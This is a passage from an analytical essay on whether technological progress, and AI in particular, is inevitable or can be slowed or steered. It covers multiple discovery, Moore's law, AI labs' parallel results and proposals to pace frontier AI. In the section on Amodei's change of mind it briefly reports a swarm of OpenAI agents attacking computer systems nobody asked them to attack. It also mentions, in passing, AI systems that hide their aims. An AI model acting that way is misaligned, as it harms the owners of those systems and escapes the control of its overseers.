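A high correlation is also weak evidence that inventions close together in time arrive in a fixed order. Suppose that 52 inventions fall into four stages of 13, that every region passes through the stages in the same order, and that the order within each stage is random. The rank correlation between two regions would average about 0.94. Kelly doesn't say which kind of coefficient he used, but his 0.93 is roughly what one would expect if only the broad stages were fixed.

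The regions also differed in how isolated they were. Africa and Eurasia are joined by land, and the first Americans brought whatever their ancestors knew. The Americas were then cut off for the longest, and including them lowers the correlation. Even if inventions arrive in a similar order, their dates can vary widely between regions. By Kelly's own account, West Africans made steel centuries before the Chinese did, and the Chinese had paper money centuries before Europeans.

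Separate societies can nevertheless arrive at strikingly similar inventions. Hunters in the Amazon and in the islands of Southeast Asia both invented the blowgun. Both padded the dart with fibre, poisoned its tip, and learned to hold the tube with their hands near the mouth while moving the far end in small circles. They hunted similar prey high up in dense forest and had similar materials. This is good evidence that a problem can have one best solution, at least when the conditions match.

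Barnett and colleagues count the wheel among the technologies that distant civilisations developed independently. Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, even though the Maya built paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Kelly argues that the wheel's absence suggests the peoples of the Americas invented their other key technologies themselves, because if they had imported those from the Old World, they would have imported the wheel too.

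Kelly's inference is reasonable, but it supports only the claim that American inventions were independent, not the claim that they followed a fixed course. Some historians explain the missing carts by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago disagrees, because people could have pushed wheelbarrows and the Incas had llamas. Either way, the toys show that somebody had the idea of a wheel and that it did not lead to wheeled transport. In Kelly's terms, the wheel was inevitable at most in the weaker sense. Drago notes that nobody can test whether Americans would have built carts given another thousand years, because Europeans arrived first.

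### Lines that stay straight

Kelly's example of a steady rate of progress is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie reads the same trend as a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his account, chip makers expected the doubling and feared that their rivals would achieve it, so they planned products and paid for research and factories to keep to that schedule, and this spending made the prediction come true.

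Physics still matters in MacKenzie's account, because no amount of planning could have doubled the speed of airliners every two years. If investment stopped, Kelly's reading implies that progress would continue at roughly the old rate, while MacKenzie's implies that it would slow. Decades of steady doubling are consistent with both readings, because companies kept investing throughout.

AI now has its own trend lines. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which was above the trend. Meanwhile, capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Fortune reported in October that their plans for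 2026 total as much as $740 billion, up to 80% more.

These sums don't give a price per point, because they include things other than AI and much of the computing power serves customers instead of developing new models. How straight the line looks also depends on how Epoch spaces its scale. Still, some of the world's richest companies have been pushing the trend upwards. Nobody has tried and failed to change it, or seen what happens when those companies stop.

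Drago argues that people also chose to start the boom. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect much success. Drago believes such choices brought general AI decades closer. That figure is a guess, and Clancy's work gives a reason to doubt it, since an idea with obvious promise attracts other people. But even a delay of a few years would have changed which companies and governments could lead.

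### Two labs and one hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models made a multiple discovery. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the result. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes $2^n$ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which conjectured that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$.

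Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, and describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. OpenAI's paper is dated 25 October, so Claude can't have copied it. The hypothesis had stood for 27 years before both companies refuted it in the same month. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that in November both companies also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the statement that P ≠ NP.

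Near-simultaneous results are not always independent discoveries. In September, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company began the effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It then put about 10,000 AI agents to work, at a cost of millions of dollars. Willison, a programmer and blogger, recounts that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had been working on the problem for almost a year and had a breakthrough on 15 August. A rumour that a problem has been solved can help a rival decide where to spend money, even if it reveals none of the proof.

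Even without rumours, the two labs have much in common. They train similar kinds of model on much of the same published research and aim them at the same well-known open problems. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper cites 92 earlier works, all available to OpenAI. The labs resemble Weart's physicists more than they resemble the Maya and the Spanish.

This shared background doesn't undermine Ogburn and Thomas's claim, which was about what happens once the preconditions exist. If either lab had stopped working on 3-SAT, the other would have refuted the hypothesis within weeks. But the labs' models are among those preconditions, and two results from the same industry in the same month can't show that somebody was bound to build such models by 2026.

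Two striking pairs also do not show how often the labs duplicate each other's discoveries. Aaronson credits OpenAI alone with another result, the exact value of the exponent that governs how fast computers can multiply large matrices. To estimate the rate, someone would have to take all of one lab's discoveries and count how many the other made without hearing of them. Researchers could also give 3-SAT repeatedly to a model trained before October 2026 and record how often it finds a fast algorithm. That would be a small rerun of history, which Kelly thought impossible without a time machine, but it would cover only what happens after the model is built.

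## Whether AI can be stopped or steered

Even if inventions arrived in a fixed order, people could still decide not to make one. Barnett and colleagues argue that competition rules this out for AI. They deny that anyone can choose between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them. In their view, people can only hasten full automation or "wait for others to initiate it".

### Why nobody could refuse

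Barnett and colleagues argue that people discover the tech tree rather than design it, and that a society can easily restrain a technology only when an alternative works about as well and is nearly as cheap. If a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", they expect efforts to prevent it to fail, although delay and regulation may be possible. They put full automation in this class because a machine could in principle do any task, so a country that refused AI would soon fall far behind. They also expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them, because a person with better cleaning tools must still be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

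The claim about the tech tree resembles Arthur's view that technologies come from earlier ones, and it rests on the same kinds of evidence as Kelly's fixed sequence. Barnett and colleagues cite Merton but neither Arthur nor Kelly. Some writers on AI do use Kelly by name. The book *You On AI* says his argument "has haunted" its author, in a passage reproduced in the You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Technium*. But neither Arthur's theory nor Kelly's explains why every country would have to automate every job. Arthur takes human inventiveness as given, and Kelly thinks people may decline a technology they could have, such as human cloning.

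Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that competition could leave groups no choice about adopting a technology. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that any group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if a rival gains an advantage from it, the group must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the rival. Technology opens a door, he said, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, similarly argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion by others.

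Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese forgot how. This lasted about 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannon and said he would return with more. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan could hold out for so long only because it was an island.

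Japan's policy eventually failed, as Dafoe's theory predicts. But most people who lived under it died before it ended, so anyone who says "it can only be delayed" may be conceding a great deal. Competition also forces a choice only when a rival is able and free to use the technology. Whether it will force one about AI depends on how many countries and companies can build advanced systems, and on whether they can make agreements that each can check.

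### Amodei's change of mind

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied similar reasoning to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he called the coming transition "turbulent and inevitable". He thought powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor, and that stopping or even substantially slowing it was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if all the democracies did, authoritarian countries would carry on.

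He did think a "slight moderation" was possible. Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment could slow the autocracies by a few years, and democracies could use that lead to build AI more carefully, under common legal rules. In the same essay he called the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling".

Eight months later, Amodei (2026) shifted his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, then coordinating with authoritarian governments. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called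 stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted legislation to include speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

Between January and September, Amodei became more worried about the danger and came to think a coordinated slowdown was worth attempting, although the transistor had been invented long before and the competitors were much the same. How much restraint is possible therefore depends partly on how much risk the competitors see.

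ABC News reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly committed to the outside evaluators, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Such endorsements are easy to make until a company has to give up a lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf rejects inevitability altogether, arguing that regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

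### What counts as a decisive advantage

Drago calls the argument of Barnett and colleagues unfalsifiable because its defenders can say that a technology's advantage was decisive if people develop it and was not decisive if they don't.

The charge is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues explain the restraint on nuclear power by the availability of coal, gas and hydroelectricity, and the absence of human cloning by the decades it would take to bring benefits. Anyone could have estimated the cost of substitutes and the wait for benefits beforehand, so these explanations are not circular. But Barnett and colleagues set no thresholds, so they can decide afterwards whether a technology qualified.

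They could define a decisive technology in advance. Independent forecasters might call a technology decisive if they expected it to add at least two percentage points a year to an adopter's economic growth within ten years, or to let its army defeat an otherwise equal opponent. They would also have to expect that no substitute could provide even half of this advantage. A country growing at 4% a year would be about 47% richer after 20 years than one that started equally rich and grew at 2%. These thresholds are arbitrary, but they would select technologies without regard to what later happened to them. The claim would also need a deadline, because without one it could never fail. For example, it would fail if countries able to build several of these technologies went without them for 30 years.

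The relevant substitute for full automation is AI that assists people. A country that refused all AI would probably fall behind, but this doesn't show how much it would lose by stopping short of full automation. The cleaning example leaves out the option of having one person supervise many robots. If one supervisor could oversee fifty rooms that used to need fifty cleaners, the work would take 98% less labour, and a rival with no supervisors would save only the remaining 2%. A rule requiring human supervisors would do more to keep people in control of the machines than to keep them in work.

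### Where people have held back

Barnett and colleagues cite several past attempts to control technology. Their outcomes look more varied when we separate delay, limits on use and abandonment.

| Technology | Delay | Limits on use or spread | Abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Decades of little new building in the United States | Strict licensing | By some countries, including Germany |
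| Nuclear weapons | Slow spread between countries | Non-proliferation agreements; no use in war since 1945 | By South Africa, which dismantled its own |
| Human cloning | About one generation so far | Bans in many countries | Too early to tell |
| Strong encryption in the 1990s | A few years at most | US export rules, later relaxed | None |

Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the true test, because no conventional weapon comes close to their power. They stress that many countries built them. But only nine have them today. Others, such as Germany and Japan, could build them but have not, though some of these countries rely on an ally's weapons for protection. Nuclear weapons are therefore strong evidence both that the leading powers won't abandon a decisive technology and that governments can limit its spread for decades.

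The US government tried to control strong encryption by classing it as a munition and promoting the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a way to read messages. Barnett and colleagues report that these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. Software is harder to control than nuclear weapons because anyone can copy it, whereas a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make.

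Advanced AI has something in common with both. Training the largest models takes scarce chips and huge data centres, which governments can find and regulate, but a finished model is a file that somebody can steal or publish. If the cost of a given capability keeps halving every six or seven months, as Kelly estimates, chip controls will delay any particular capability by only a few years. They could delay the most advanced systems for longer, since those will keep needing the most computing power.

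Human cloning has stayed undeveloped for about a generation. Barnett and colleagues argue that this restraint has never faced much pressure, because cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. Their argument is reasonable, and it makes cloning a poor guide to whether AI can be stopped.

The researcher Katja Grace collected less famous cases of restraint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). American regulators blocked trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s. Biologists briefly suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, until they had agreed on safety rules that limited its use. These cases show that people sometimes hold back despite strong incentives, but they can't show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Failures are also easier to notice, because the resulting technology is visible.

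### Changing the order

People who can't stop a technology may still be able to build another one first. Differential technological development means deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others, usually safer ones over more dangerous ones. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which engineers could have invented before the car. Safer technologies also include countermeasures, such as a vaccine developed before a disease spreads, and substitutes that do the same job with less harm.

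Drago's main example is renewable energy, a substitute for fossil fuels. It could not compete with them for a long time, but governments and investors supported it until it could. Makers of solar panels also learned to produce them more cheaply as they produced more. This answers part of the argument about decisive advantages. Barnett and colleagues take the presence of substitutes as given when they explain why restraint is easy, but the history of solar power suggests that people can create the substitutes they need.

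The parallel with AI is imperfect, because solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, while assistive AI would have to match the cost of automation and still pay a person. Drago thinks assistive AI can have an advantage for a while because it has more potential customers, which lets its makers improve it faster. He wants developers to build models that belong to individual users and learn from their knowledge, along with powerful tools for narrow scientific tasks. He co-founded a company that builds such personal models, so he has a commercial stake in this future, as Barnett and colleagues have in theirs. He concedes that the market would shrink if automation took away people's incomes first, which is why he wants to start now.

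Dafoe considers the general idea very important but doubts that it is easy to carry out. Somebody must find two paths that would both work, predict the consequences of each, and push on one that others would have neglected. Safety work may also duplicate what the market would have supplied. Researchers concerned about safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. The method turned out to make commercial chatbots useful, and Dafoe suggests that without these researchers, companies might have developed it about two years later. He would still invest heavily in safety, preferring problems that companies have little reason to solve in time, such as AI systems that hide their aims.

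Accidents can also change the course of events. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false. A different officer might have helped to start a nuclear war. Small random shifts in timing can also add up. If each of 100 successive inventions arrives early or late at random, typically by a year, the last will typically be about ten years early or late.

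However, a difference in timing need not change the eventual outcome. Dafoe points out that Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war paths of economic growth within a decade of being devastated in the Second World War, which suggests that some forces return history to its earlier course. Accidents have more lasting effects when an early lead locks in one design, as in Arthur's work on path dependence, or when a single event could end the process altogether.

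People also make choices after an invention exists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that businesses can use AI to do the same work with fewer people or to do more work with the same number. He expects the market to produce both in the end, but thinks AI companies may be able to steer their customers towards the second and so delay some job losses. Dafoe's theory suggests that competition limits this choice, because a business that keeps more staff than it needs may lose out to a cheaper rival. Public institutions such as courts and schools face less of this pressure.

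### "It will happen anyway"

Barnett and colleagues also argue that full automation is desirable and that people should accelerate it. They expect material abundance, cures that greatly extend lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. These hopes may justify haste, but the inevitability of automation would not be a further reason to hurry. Even if an earthquake is certain to strike a city, its residents benefit from having time to strengthen their buildings first.

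If AI progress is inevitable, the case for joining in is also weaker, because someone who builds a system that others would have built a month later deserves little credit for its cures, just as they deserve little blame for its harms. ABC News reported that Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, described colleagues who felt trapped because they thought that if they stopped, "other, less conscientious people" would take their place. This is a reason to stay only if they do the work more safely than their replacements would, and if that added safety outweighs any harm they do by speeding up the race.

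An inevitable change also need not come soon. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to assist workers at first and replace them only in the long run, and their essay gives no date. Drago finds it inconsistent that Mechanize calls the outcome certain while recruiting engineers to bring it about. The company can reply that the outcome is fixed and only its date can change. But if people can hasten the outcome, they can presumably also delay it, so Barnett and colleagues have to show that earlier is better.

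Whether hastening automation is worthwhile depends on how it changes the risks. Hastening it by a year brings forward one year of benefits. If this also raises the chance of a permanent disaster by $p$, and such a disaster would destroy $N$ years of similar benefits, haste is worthwhile only if $pN < 1$. The extra risk must be below 2% for someone who counts 50 years of benefits, roughly the remaining lives of people now alive, and below 0.1% for someone who counts a thousand years. Amodei believes that researchers could greatly reduce the danger if they spent an extra year or two on making AI safe. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to learn much from.

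In an article that Drago quotes, Barnett himself put the chance that AI drives human wages below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize expects redistribution, investments and charity to support people who can no longer live on their wages, though Barnett has acknowledged that people could also lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Governments would have to arrange much of that support before wages fell, and faster automation would give them less time to do it.
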